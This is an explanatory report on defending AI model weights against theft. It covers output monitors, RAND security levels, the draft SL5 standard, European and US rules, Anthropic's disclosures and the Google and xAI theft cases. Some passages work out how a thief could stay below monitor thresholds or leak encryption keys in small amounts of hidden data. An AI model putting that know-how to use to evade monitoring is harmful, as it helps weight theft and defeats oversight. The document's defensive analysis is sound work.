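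The guarantee against false alarms holds only if the honest answers used for calibration come from a period when nobody had compromised the server, and later traffic resembles them in prompts, model, hardware and software. But customers' requests change over time, and a thief with accomplices can choose some of them. The 1% limit applies to a single monitored stream, so a developer that ran a separate monitor on each of 10,000 servers could expect up to 100 false alarms over the system's lifetime.

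More calibration data would probably help against slow leaks. With only 125 answers to estimate q, the formula gives 5.6% even for a kind of mismatch that never occurred among them, so a thief who causes such mismatches in 5% of answers stays below the estimate. With 12,500 answers, q would fall to 0.06%, and the thief's 5% would be far above it. The researchers did not test this, and it wouldn't help where honest mismatches really are common.

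The contrast between the two attackers is a strong argument for keeping the seed off the inference server, for instance by choosing tokens on a separate, isolated machine. The tested attacks also relied on the service reporting the probabilities of alternative tokens to the customer. A developer could block the attacks as tested by withholding these probabilities, though a slower leak might still be possible.

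### Slow leaks and short secrets

The fastest leak that the monitor missed on Qwen3-30B was about 0.03 bits a token. At that rate, a 1-terabyte model needs

8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 0.03 ≈ 270 trillion tokens.

At roughly 4 bytes a token, a service that sends out 1 terabyte of text a day would take almost three years to produce that many tokens, even if the thief could use every answer.

Much larger services give less protection. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* considers 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, with 0.1 bits of hidden data in every token:

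200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second,

which is enough to send 1 terabyte in 2.3 days. This is a worst case, in which the chips never rest and the thief both controls and receives every answer. At the share of a service's output that Brown and colleagues assumed, 1 in 5,000, the same theft would take about 32 years. A thief who shrank the weights first would need less time in either case.

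A short secret is much harder to protect. At 0.03 bits per token, an attacker could send a typical 256-bit encryption key in about 8,500 tokens, or about 30 answers of the average length Qwen3-30B gave in the experiment. Even the attacker who didn't know the seed could have sent a few hundred bits before the alarm typically went off.

Rinberg and colleagues describe how a leaked key could lead to the loss of a whole model. An intruder who has copied an encrypted backup of the weights from a poorly guarded storage site needs only the key from the main data centre to read it. The key is so small that no upload limit or verifier would reliably stop it from getting out. They recommend restricting and logging every attempt to restore a backup, and encrypting backups with keys that special hardware protects, since an inference server that never holds the keys can't leak them.

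## What expert reports, standards and laws ask for

Specific advice on how much data a weight server may send comes mainly from RAND's 2024 report and the draft SL5 standard that builds on it. Laws in Europe and some American states now require certain developers to protect their weights, but in much more general terms.

### How RAND arrived at its lists

RAND interviewed 32 people for the report. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, eight of them in security. The others were six government security specialists, six people from the security industry, four independent AI experts and two experts on insider threats. RAND also drew on academic papers, government guidance and press reports.

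An attack was included in the list of 38 if there was evidence that someone had used it on a real target, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that had never become public. Outsiders can't check those secret cases, which involve a few advanced techniques used by state hackers.

The experts then scored how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Most commented on only a minority of the attacks, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the published scores are rough summaries of opinion rather than averages. RAND generally assigned the defence against an attack to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 for it. Eight attacks scored 1 for everyone except state hackers, so a developer needs defences against those attacks only from SL4 upwards.

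The record of past attacks is the only measured part of this work. It shows that the attacks are possible but gives no success rate against AI companies, and RAND notes that it understates what states can do because many of their operations never become known. Everything else is judgement, including the figure in every output limit. RAND did not test its lists against attackers and does not present them as a complete standard.

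The experts' agreement on a level is some guide to how much to trust it. They largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but disagreed about what would stop the most capable attackers. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also had a "heated debate" about limits on output rates. Some considered these limits extremely useful and compatible with legitimate use, while others considered them ineffective and severely harmful to it.

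### What RAND recommends at each level

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. These are the ones that matter most for outbound data and insiders:

| Level | Where the weights are | Access to them | Outbound data | Insiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Mainly in standard cloud data centres | Relevant groups of staff, with a log of each access | Commercial firewall | Basic security training |
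| SL2 | Servers only, never laptops | Relevant staff, using hardware security keys | Encryption of weights in transit | Outside this level's scope |
| SL3 | A few central locations, on dedicated machines | Software that makes copying difficult | Automated detection of unusual traffic; under 1% of the weights' size a year through one type of interface | Background checks; screening every six months for people with access |
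| SL4 | Physically separate, protected sites | Single-purpose hardware at every external connection | Hardware cap on all connections together, for example 5% of the weights' size a year | Vetting modelled on the US programme for nuclear weapons staff |
| SL5 | A completely isolated network, or sealed devices that can't output the weights | External connections only where production depends on them | At most 50 gigabytes a month from the isolated network, by any means | Nobody works on the system alone |

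The biggest change for staff is that, at SL3, even authorised people can no longer read the weight file directly. RAND offers developers three ways to let staff work without direct access. The security team can approve particular functions, such as one that takes in text and returns the model's answer. These functions need careful review, because an engineer could copy the whole model by repeatedly running a function that returns a single weight. Researchers who need to run their own code can use a server with a strict output limit, or work in an isolated room with unlimited output if no storage device enters or leaves.

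RAND would allow at most 100 people to use the output-limited server, 50 to use the isolated room and 20 to make copies of the weights. Each full copy would need approval from several people, including a senior executive. Some of the experts wanted at most a few dozen people to have any access, while others saw no need for such a reduction. RAND acknowledges that much of the software that researchers now use for debugging and studying models' internals wouldn't qualify, because it needs full access to the weights.

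The advice on insiders has few measured figures behind it. One comes from a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking data, which found that people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of cases. This supports training staff to report such behaviour. But the study leaves out thieves who weren't caught, and the figure doesn't show how often innocent colleagues behave the same way.

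SL4 adds confidential computing, in which a chip decrypts and processes the weights inside a sealed area that the rest of the machine can't read. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that it's important, but in 2024 the versions for AI chips weren't ready for commercial use and didn't protect against physical attacks.

RAND's benchmarks include automatically blocking suspicious requests and suspending the accounts that send them. For servers that send too much data, the benchmarks call for anomaly detection and a response to alerts, but not automatic quarantine.

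### RAND's limits in gigabytes

For a 1-terabyte model, RAND's SL3 output limit of 1% a year comes to 10 gigabytes. RAND's example of a server that returns at most 400 kilobytes an hour stays within that limit, since it would return at most 3.5 gigabytes a year.

In another example, RAND suggests that each approved researcher could have a quota of 1 gigabyte a month, with a fixed number of accounts, perhaps 50. One researcher could then take out 12 gigabytes a year, which is already over the limit, and all 50 together could take out 600 gigabytes. The quota is still a good defence against a lone insider, who would need 83 years to remove the model, but an intruder who took over all 50 accounts would need 20 months.

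The intruder would need less time to steal a smaller copy, so RAND tells developers to assume that the intruder will keep only 4 bits of each weight, and that even a quarter of the weights might be useful if the model is a mixture of experts. Altogether, RAND advises treating the weights as at least ten times smaller than the file, which reduces the SL3 limit in this example from 10 gigabytes a year to 1.

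At SL4, the 5% allowance for a one-terabyte weight file is 50 gigabytes a year. A thief who used the whole allowance would need 20 years to take the full file, but the allowance also has to cover all legitimate output. That leaves 137 megabytes a day for everything, or about 34,000 ordinary answers. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues estimate that OpenAI produces 1 terabyte of text a day, which is about 7,300 times as much. A developer could spread a public service over thousands of protected sites, each with its own copy of the weights and its own cap, but the caps would add up, as they do for a fleet of servers.

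Both sides of the debate have a point, because the burden a limit places on a service depends on how much data the service has to send. RAND wanted more research before anyone settled on a threshold.

The SL5 limit of 50 gigabytes a month, or 600 gigabytes a year, looks oddly generous. It is twelve times what the SL4 cap allows for a 1-terabyte model, and it is stricter than that cap only for models above 12 terabytes. RAND expected models to grow substantially. The SL5 limit also covers everything that leaves the isolated network, including discs that several people have approved, and the SL4 cap on continuous connections still applies. A developer with a 1-terabyte model shouldn't adopt the 50-gigabyte limit on its own.

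RAND proposes running public services on sealed devices instead of from the isolated network. These devices would be modelled on those that guard the most sensitive encryption keys, and would answer requests but have no way to output the weights. In 2024, RAND knew of no existing device of this kind.

### The draft SL5 standard

Thiergart and colleagues worked out what a developer would have to build to reach SL5. Their draft concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and vetting programmes, so that a developer with these in place could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The contributors include OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security, though contributing doesn't imply endorsement, according to the draft. The first version, 0.1, dates from March 2026, and the SL5 Task Force (2026) updated it on June 4 without changing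 the version number. The task force's researchers are also building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with leading developers, according to MATS, a research training programme.

The design has two layers. The outer layer is a network with no external connections, which can include several data centres and offices joined by encrypted links. Each link passes through at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic. The inner layer consists of enclaves that hold the weights. Each enclave occupies a single building and runs only software that the developer has tested and signed. Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave, and anything larger travels on encrypted physical media.

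The outer network has no publicly accessible components, so the draft covers only a developer's internal use of its models. Its main use case is a company close to automating AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect a model at such a company to be worth more for internal research than for serving customers. A developer that also sells access to the model would need other protection for the copies that serve the public.

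Automated research could strain the assumption behind the cap, that the models are "substantially larger" than the outputs that have to leave the enclave. Suppose 10,000 copies of a model each write 50 tokens a second, at 4 bytes a token:

10,000 × 50 × 4 = 2,000,000 bytes a second, or 173 gigabytes a day.

If all the output left the enclave, it would equal the size of a 1-terabyte model in less than six days. The design therefore depends on the draft's suggestions for reducing output, such as keeping the model's intermediate reasoning inside. If 99% of the text stayed in the enclave, that much text would take about 19 months to leave. But the draft also places the experiments outside the enclaves, so the instructions for them have to cross the boundary all day.

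Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a long-distance connection can withstand state hackers, even with several encryption devices in a row. How much the rule on physical media would hinder training across several sites depends on the answer.

They are also unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. RAND expected SL5 to need assistance from the national security community. Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report, goes further in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* and proposes a national programme to develop the hardware, software, facilities and personnel security that SL5 requires. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that the US government should take responsibility for the security of leading AI companies instead of leaving it to them as a business decision.

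### NIST's control on exfiltration

The draft standard presents its hardware cap as guidance on SC-7(10), an existing control in NIST's catalogue. The control requires an organisation to prevent the exfiltration of information and to test for exfiltration at intervals the organisation chooses.

NIST's notes on control SC-7(10) list techniques an organisation can use, including enforcing message formats, disconnecting unneeded external connections, looking for hidden data, and watching for machines that regularly contact an outside controller. Another is comparing the volume and type of traffic with what the organisation expects, which is the basis of a volume threshold. But NIST gives no maximum volume and doesn't require automatic quarantine. A developer could follow SC-7(10) with or without a bandwidth cap, so customers can't infer much from its compliance about how much data its servers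 can send.

The control covers every kind of information in every kind of organisation, so NIST could hardly have chosen one testing frequency for all of them. Thiergart and colleagues add the hard cap but don't specify a frequency either. RAND is more demanding about testing. At SL4, it would place software inside the protected site that continually tries to copy itself and contact an outside address, and have a team of people look for ways out that the software misses.

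### Know-how is harder to contain

A developer that met every limit on outbound data could still lose the techniques behind its models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's method to these techniques, which they call algorithmic insights, and identified 44 ways to steal or leak them. They cite an estimate that better techniques halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A competitor that stole these techniques could therefore save years of work.

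Insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, so a developer can't gather them into one protected building. They are also small enough to get past a limit on outgoing data. Under RAND's example limit of 400 kilobytes an hour, a terabyte of weights would take centuries to send out, but the text of about a hundred ordinary answers could leave every hour, more than enough for a research memo.

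The specialists in the study considered recruiting or deceiving staff highly feasible for attackers at every level, including amateurs. Employees can also reveal insights at conferences or in casual conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore rely mainly on compartmentalisation, limiting how much of the information any one person or system has. At the highest levels this could involve shielded offices and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication, which would disrupt daily work more than guarding a weight file does.

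These measures supplement the protection of weights rather than replace it, partly because stolen weights can reveal some of the techniques used to make them. The study allows a developer to protect weights and insights at different levels, for example SL4 for weights and only the second level for insights. Like the 2024 report, it relies mostly on expert judgement.

### The European code of practice

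The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to protect those models. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice to help developers comply. The code is voluntary, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Developers can show that they comply in other ways, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), but the Commission has had the power to enforce the underlying rules since August 2, 2026.

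ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the code requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity" for models and their physical infrastructure throughout a model's life. The aim is to prevent unauthorised release, access and theft, including by insiders.

The security appendix of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives output rate limiting as an example of how to harden the interfaces through which software accesses unreleased weights. It sets no rate and doesn't require automatic cut-off. Signatories also accept that appropriate measures will often have to match at least the state of the art, so if hardware caps on egress became common among leading developers, a signatory without one might find it harder to justify its choice.

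METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template from an AI evaluation organisation, draws mainly on the code. It includes encryption of weights, limits on unmonitored staff access, and other measures against insiders. METR exempts models less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, presumably because a thief would gain little from stealing them.

### California and Illinois

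The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish and follow a safety framework. The governor signed it on September 29, 2025. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by anyone inside or outside the company. The law lets developers choose their protections and does not mention egress limits or automatic cut-off.

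SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but most thefts of weights might not qualify. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that exfiltration of weights counts as such an incident if it results in death or bodily injury. A foreign intelligence service could steal a model and use it secretly for years without the theft becoming reportable under that provision.

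The published frameworks may reveal little about how developers limit outbound data, because the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* allows a developer to redact details to protect its cybersecurity or trade secrets. A threshold for outbound data volume would be an obvious detail to redact. The developer must describe the kind of information it removed and explain why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years.

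From January 1, 2027, Illinois's AI Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed on July 6, 2026, will require large developers to adopt, and not just describe, safeguards against theft of their weights, tampering and unauthorised access, according to Nee in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*.

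## What AI developers disclose and what reviewers have found

Anthropic has publicly described its egress controls several times since May 2025, so outsiders can compare its accounts to see what changed, but they will find it much harder to learn how well the controls work.

### Anthropic's account of May 2025

Anthropic uses its own scale of AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, which is easy to confuse with RAND's SL1 to SL5. A model's ASL depends on how dangerous the model could be, and sets the protection it needs. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promises that models at ASL-3 will be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It first applied this standard in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear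 weapons.

Anthropic says it introduced more than 100 new security controls to protect model weights. Many follow established practice at other security-conscious organisations, but it calls the limits on outbound bandwidth a "more unique, experimental control". The company describes these limits as "preliminary" and expects to lower them over time. It also saw them as preparation for keeping weights on networks with no outside connection, which it may eventually have to do.

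A second control limits who can reach the weights. An employee who needs access must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get another person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically, so few people have access at any moment and the security team has fewer accounts to watch. The bandwidth limit matters more against an intruder who takes over an inference server, because the weights are already in the server's memory and the intruder doesn't need approval to reach them.

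Anthropic's 2025 policy calls for access controls, monitoring, plans for audits and roughly 5–10% of staff in security work (the company had 5.2%). It does not mention a bandwidth limit. Anthropic chose the limit as one way to meet a general promise, and could loosen it without breaking any specific promise.

### The attackers Anthropic left out

The ASL-3 promise covers activist hackers, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. It excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic. It also excludes about ten non-state groups with state-scale resources, which could build new attacks from software flaws nobody else knows about.

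Anthropic classifies insiders by access rather than skill. A basic insider has neither permanent nor temporary access to systems that process model weights, while a sophisticated insider has permanent access or can request temporary access. A recruiter with an office account is therefore a basic insider, and an engineer who maintains the inference servers is a sophisticated one, even if the engineer knows nothing about hacking. The company promises robust controls against basic insiders, but the promise excludes sophisticated insiders and anyone a state has recruited or coerced, who are the insiders against whom egress controls matter most.

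Anthropic doesn't promise to stop the groups it leaves out of scope, but it still has defences against them. The two-person rule applies to the employees who can request access, and a bandwidth cap slows spies as much as criminals if neither can change it.

The policy excludes the most capable groups on the grounds that further tests should confirm that the model wouldn't meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. That argument is reasonable for a state with its own weapons programme. The policy gives no such reason for excluding sophisticated insiders, who could sell the weights to somebody with much more to gain from them.

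### What changed in 2026

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic no longer calls the bandwidth limits preliminary. It describes them as network-level restrictions that make large-scale theft of "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. This is a more modest claim than its 2025 aim of making undetected theft very difficult.

Other controls on the February list cover routes that a bandwidth limit does little to block. Restrictions on cloud storage stop anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's perimeter. Anthropic also rejects operations on sensitive systems requested from unapproved network locations, so a stolen password is of little use on the thief's own computer. Users of privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour.

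In a separate report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes automatic tests of its network rules. If two machines should not be able to send each other traffic, a test checks that they can't. Such tests are better evidence than a list of controls, but Anthropic says it runs them "where appropriate" and doesn't say how often they fail. The passages on weight security in the two reports are nearly identical, so the second doesn't confirm the first.

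A new version of the policy was in force by February. Anthropic kept the broad goals that earlier versions had set for each ASL but dropped the lists of required controls, which it had found "overly rigid". Outsiders can check a specific requirement more easily than a promise of high protection, although lists go out of date and the old one for ASL-3 would not have guaranteed a bandwidth limit.

Anthropic also changed its reason for leaving out the strongest attackers. In 2025 it expected them to gain little from the model. In February 2026 it said that stopping them would take more investment in security than it had made so far. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic wrote in its August risk report that neither it nor any other leading developer had good enough security for models at least as capable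 as Claude Opus 4. The new reason is franker and more worrying because it no longer rests on the assumption that a theft by a state would do little extra harm.

The August report also corrects the one from February. The Next Web quotes Anthropic's admission that the earlier assessment "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Outside contractors rate the model's answers on these platforms, where both the missing biological-misuse filters and the stolen key were found. Anthropic now rates the risk that its models posed in February as low, up from the "very low" it originally published. The February list of controls could have been entirely accurate and still have missed this problem. Similarly, a bandwidth limit can miss a network that nobody thought to include.

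The commentator thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was sceptical of these reports at first but now credits Anthropic with revealing a lot that it didn't have to, some of it alarming. He found the August report moderately reassuring overall, assuming Anthropic isn't silently leaving out the worst.

### Measures at OpenAI and Meta

In 2025, press reports described a default-deny policy for outbound connections at OpenAI. The term "default-deny" does not specify which machines the policy covers, and applying it to office laptops would not restrict connections from an inference server.

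More recent reporting focuses on people and buildings. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times article from November. OpenAI has hired staff from the CIA and uses turnstiles and "tented spaces" to separate areas of its offices. Its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for jobs that involve monitoring its own staff. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

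Anthropic also told investors in its stock market filing that people had applied for jobs there under false identities, and that it expected more such applicants. It warned that states and competitors might pressure employees after they join. If an impostor sent by a foreign government got a job maintaining inference servers, the ASL-3 promise would not cover that threat, because it excludes both sophisticated insiders and state agents.

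| Measure | Developer | Source | Theft it could hinder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on outbound bandwidth | Anthropic | Its own reports, 2025 and 2026 | Large transfers over the network |
| Second person's approval for access to weights | Anthropic | Its own reports, 2025 and 2026 | Copying by one employee, or with one stolen account |
| Default deny for outbound connections | OpenAI | Press reports, 2025 | Transfers to unapproved destinations |
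| Separate office areas and turnstiles | OpenAI | Financial Times, 2026 | Eavesdropping and theft on the premises |
| Closed building for one laboratory | Meta | Financial Times, 2026 | Eavesdropping and theft by visitors or other staff |

The table doesn't rank the companies, since any company may have controls it hasn't described. The office measures mainly protect know-how and staff computers, and would protect the weights only if copies were in those offices.

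### The dispute over cloud-provider staff

Customers can use Claude Opus 4.6 directly from Anthropic or through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. When Anthropic announced in November 2025 that Microsoft would host its models, a critic publicly argued that Anthropic was breaking its own policy.

The critic began with Anthropic's promise of strong protection against corporate espionage teams. All three cloud companies have commercial reasons to want a rival's model. An executive at one of them could send an espionage team into a data centre, where the company controls the machines and the entry records. With unlimited physical access, a skilled team could read the weights from a server's memory. The critic estimated only about a 6% chance that any of the three would consider an attempt worth the risk in the following year, but Anthropic's promise covered capable teams with no exception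 for those that seemed unlikely to try.

Anthropic's deputy head of security replied that the ASL-3 protections applied to every cloud that hosted its models, but declined to discuss particular partners. Another employee answered that the scenario was out of scope because the policy excludes sophisticated insiders, and an insider can be anyone with authorised access, regardless of employer. The critic objected that the policy's definitions refer to "internal employees". The critic estimated that the broader reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, while most readers would expect 50 to 100.

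The employee then narrowed the definition, saying the exclusion was meant for people with authorised access to the weights. A technician who can only touch or log in to the same machines doesn't have that access. The employee didn't know why the policy used broader wording. The narrower definition put most data-centre staff back in scope, and the employee had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against them too, but didn't know all the details of how the company had vetted its partners' security.

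The second answer is a stronger claim than the first and needs more evidence. One participant pointed to Amazon's Nitro system, which is designed to give Amazon's staff no way to log in to a customer's server. The participant also cited a review by the security firm NCC Group, which found no gaps in that claim. The critic replied that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of defeating such protections. Both points can be true, because blocking every login does not stop someone from tampering with the hardware. RAND's 2024 report also noted that the sealed computing areas then available for AI chips didn't protect against physical attacks.

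The critic has the better case on the wording of the policy, which requires Anthropic to document how its models meet the standard in a partner's data centres. The company's May 2025 report adds that partners must have equivalent controls, including protection against insider threats. These requirements make little sense if a partner's staff are largely out of scope. Neither side offered a test of whether anyone at a cloud provider could actually take the weights.

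Egress controls help little in this scenario. The provider runs the network, so its senior engineers may be able to lift a limit set by a customer. A team inside the building can also leave with a storage drive. Protecting the weights requires hardware that keeps them encrypted even while a chip is using them, as well as guards and access records that the provider's executives can't override.

The February 2026 risk report still counts corporate espionage among the threats that the ASL-3 protections should stop, and it still excludes insiders with persistent access to systems that process weights. Its section on weight security doesn't say whether a provider's staff count as insiders.

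### The security ratings of December 2026

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 on RAND's scale, which would mean they could stop criminal groups but not skilled state hackers. Faisal attributes the rating to two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately answered its request for comment. However, Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the assessments, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems.

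Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied OpenAI's and Anthropic's practices, said on the record that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Mehta (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that Rosen thinks better protection would require them to isolate systems from outside networks, tighten control over suppliers and restrict employees' access, all of which could slow their research. Rosen also wants the US government to share classified threat assessments with the companies. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies could do much more and that the law should require it.

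The evidence supports no rating more precise than "about SL3". ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), an Israeli account of the same report, puts both companies at SL3 or slightly below it, while Mehta's summary places them below it and her article "at or below". EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) points out that the level applies to the companies, whereas the warning about state hackers concerns their systems.

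Anthropic's objection matters for the findings on individual controls, because reviewers without internal access can't measure how much data a server could send before a cut-off and may have judged those controls too harshly or too kindly. It does much less to undermine the overall conclusion, because Anthropic itself says that it can't stop the most capable state hackers. RAND's definition of SL3 also includes insiders, while Anthropic's ASL-3 promise leaves out those who can reach the systems that hold the weights. A company could therefore keep that promise as written and still fall short of SL3.

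TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes an earlier outside report, from April 2025, that reached a similar conclusion about buildings. The report warned that spies could steal models from today's top AI data centres, and probably from sites under construction, including OpenAI's Stargate project. Co-author Edouard Harris feared that developers could end up with dozens of sites that they can't upgrade to the necessary level of security. Developers can add much of a bandwidth cap later, but shielded rooms and separate cable routes are far cheaper to include from the start.

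### What a rating reveals about a single control

A security level covers every way of stealing the weights, digital or physical. Suppose one company has a strict hardware cap on outbound data but barely checks its job applicants, while another vets its staff thoroughly but has no cap. Reviewers could place both just below SL3. Both ratings would be fair, but a customer couldn't tell from them which company would stop a terabyte from leaving over the network.

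A statement of full compliance with RAND's SL3 benchmarks would be more informative, because the benchmarks include a yearly output limit. The phrase "at or just below" doesn't establish whether that limit is met.

General security certificates have a similar drawback. Anthropic holds several, including one for ISO 27001, a widely used standard for managing information security, but a company can earn that certificate without capping outbound data. Anthropic also hires outside experts to simulate attacks on its systems, which is more relevant. The May 2025 report mentions these exercises but doesn't give their results. It also says that outside auditors suggested important improvements to an early design of the ASL-3 controls.

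Anthropic has published such results for a different control, an AI monitor that looks for harmful actions by Claude when employees use it to write code. The monitor caught 91% of 187 simulated attacks in one test, all 37 in a second and 98% of 46 in a third. It flags about 10,000 cases a week. Automatic filtering removes some of these, and a researcher reads summaries of the rest but only about 20 full transcripts.

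A comparable test of egress controls would give a hired team full control of an inference server and a harmless file as large as the model. The developer could then publish what share of the file the team extracted before the server was cut off, and how long the cut-off took. Publishing these results would tell the public far more than stating that bandwidth limits exist, while revealing less to a thief than publishing the threshold would.

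## What known thefts and leaks show

Court records usually describe thefts in more detail than companies do, including dates, file counts and how the thief was discovered. The best-documented cases at AI developers involve documents and code, which are much smaller than weight files. In the two best-known leaks of weights, the developers had shared copies themselves.

### Eighteen months of uploads at Google

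Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the software for its AI data centres. According to the Department of Justice's 2024 press release *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, he began uploading confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account on May 21, 2022, and continued at intervals until May 2, 2023. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files, then raised the count to more than 1,000 in a second indictment.

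The files described Google's AI chips, its network cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. None of the seven categories of trade secrets in the case was model weights, because a finished model's weights would not have helped Ding carry out his plan. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, he told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

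At the trial, prosecutors said Ding had stolen more than 2,000 pages. A page of plain text takes up about 3 kilobytes, so the text alone would be about 6 megabytes. Even if diagrams brought each page to 1 megabyte, the total would be about 2 gigabytes, or 0.2% of a 1-terabyte model. Over the 346 days of uploads, that averages about 6 megabytes a day, less than many slide presentations. At that rate, uploading a 1-terabyte weight file would have taken him more than 470 years. A volume threshold low enough to catch Ding would have stopped his colleagues from working.

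A rule about destinations had a better chance of stopping the uploads, but an ordinary allow-list might have failed too, because Google's engineers need to reach the same cloud service that hosted Ding's private account. A perimeter that checks who owns the storage is designed to tell the two apart. Google already had software to detect leaks and logged file transfers, but TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* reports that the uploads set off no alarms.

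Google became suspicious in December 2023, more than eighteen months after the first upload. On December 2, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account, and a company investigator questioned him. Ding said he wanted a record of his work and did not intend to leave. On December 8 he signed a statement that he had deleted his copies, and on December 26 he resigned. Google locked his laptop only after he resigned, when it learned that he had presented a company at a Chinese start-up programme. The FBI searched his home on January 6 and found the files in his online storage.

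According to the trial evidence, Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, so he did it after signing the statement. Locking his work laptop sooner would not have prevented this, because the files were already in his private account and quarantine can't recover data that has already been transferred.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit the Chinese government, but upheld the theft counts (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Ding was sentenced to one year in prison minus a day and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US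 prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). He is appealing. The US State Department has sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

Ding's lawyers said he had copied personal notes to help him remember his work, and The Wire China reports that prosecutors offered no evidence that he forwarded the secrets to anyone. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". That description helped Ding in court, but it should worry developers, because a careful thief might never be caught if a disorganised one can go unnoticed for a year and a half at a company with Google's resources.

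### A company laptop at xAI

In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Xuechen Li, one of its first twenty or so engineers. Li had helped train its Grok models and had access to every part of its technology. In its *Complaint* (2025), xAI alleges that he copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage on July 25. He resigned three days later, having accepted a job at OpenAI, and left on August 1.

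xAI says it discovered the copying on August 11, during a routine review of logs from software designed to detect and prevent exfiltration. The software had therefore recorded the transfer, but seventeen days passed before a person noticed, and Li had already been gone for ten of them. A faster response would have helped more than better detection. Had the software blocked uploads to personal storage, or alerted someone the same day, xAI could have acted while Li was still an employee.

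The size of the files is unclear. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) describes an accusation that Li took the "entire code base". xAI counts model weights among its trade secrets but doesn't mention any in its account of the copying. At roughly 40 bytes a line, ten million lines of code would take up 400 megabytes before compression. Uploading them would take under six minutes at 1.25 megabytes a second, the cap in the example for inference servers. A threshold of 100 megabytes an hour might catch an upload of that size, but it would miss one million lines, which take up 40 megabytes.

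Some companies watch employees more closely once they resign. Li made his upload three days before he resigned, so this monitoring would have started too late. A developer can review the previous month's transfers whenever somebody gives notice, which might have revealed Li's upload before his last day.

xAI relied on a certificate in which Li declared that he had returned everything, and says this persuaded it to let him leave without further investigation. Google had accepted a similar assurance from Ding. A signed promise may help in court later, but a company can't use it to find out where its files are.

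Getting the data back was difficult. xAI alleges that Li admitted the copying in a handwritten statement, with his lawyer present, and then withheld the password to the most important account. On September 2, thirty-nine days after the alleged copying, the US District Court for the Northern District of California ordered him to surrender his devices and accounts for up to two weeks (*Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order*, 2025). It also barred him from generative AI work at any competitor until xAI had confirmed that its data was deleted. The order was temporary and did not decide whether Li had stolen anything. His lawyer was concerned that parts of it might force Li to incriminate himself in a possible criminal case.

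A court can impose such terms on a named person who lives in California but not on a foreign intelligence service, so a developer that loses its weights to such a service has no comparable remedy.

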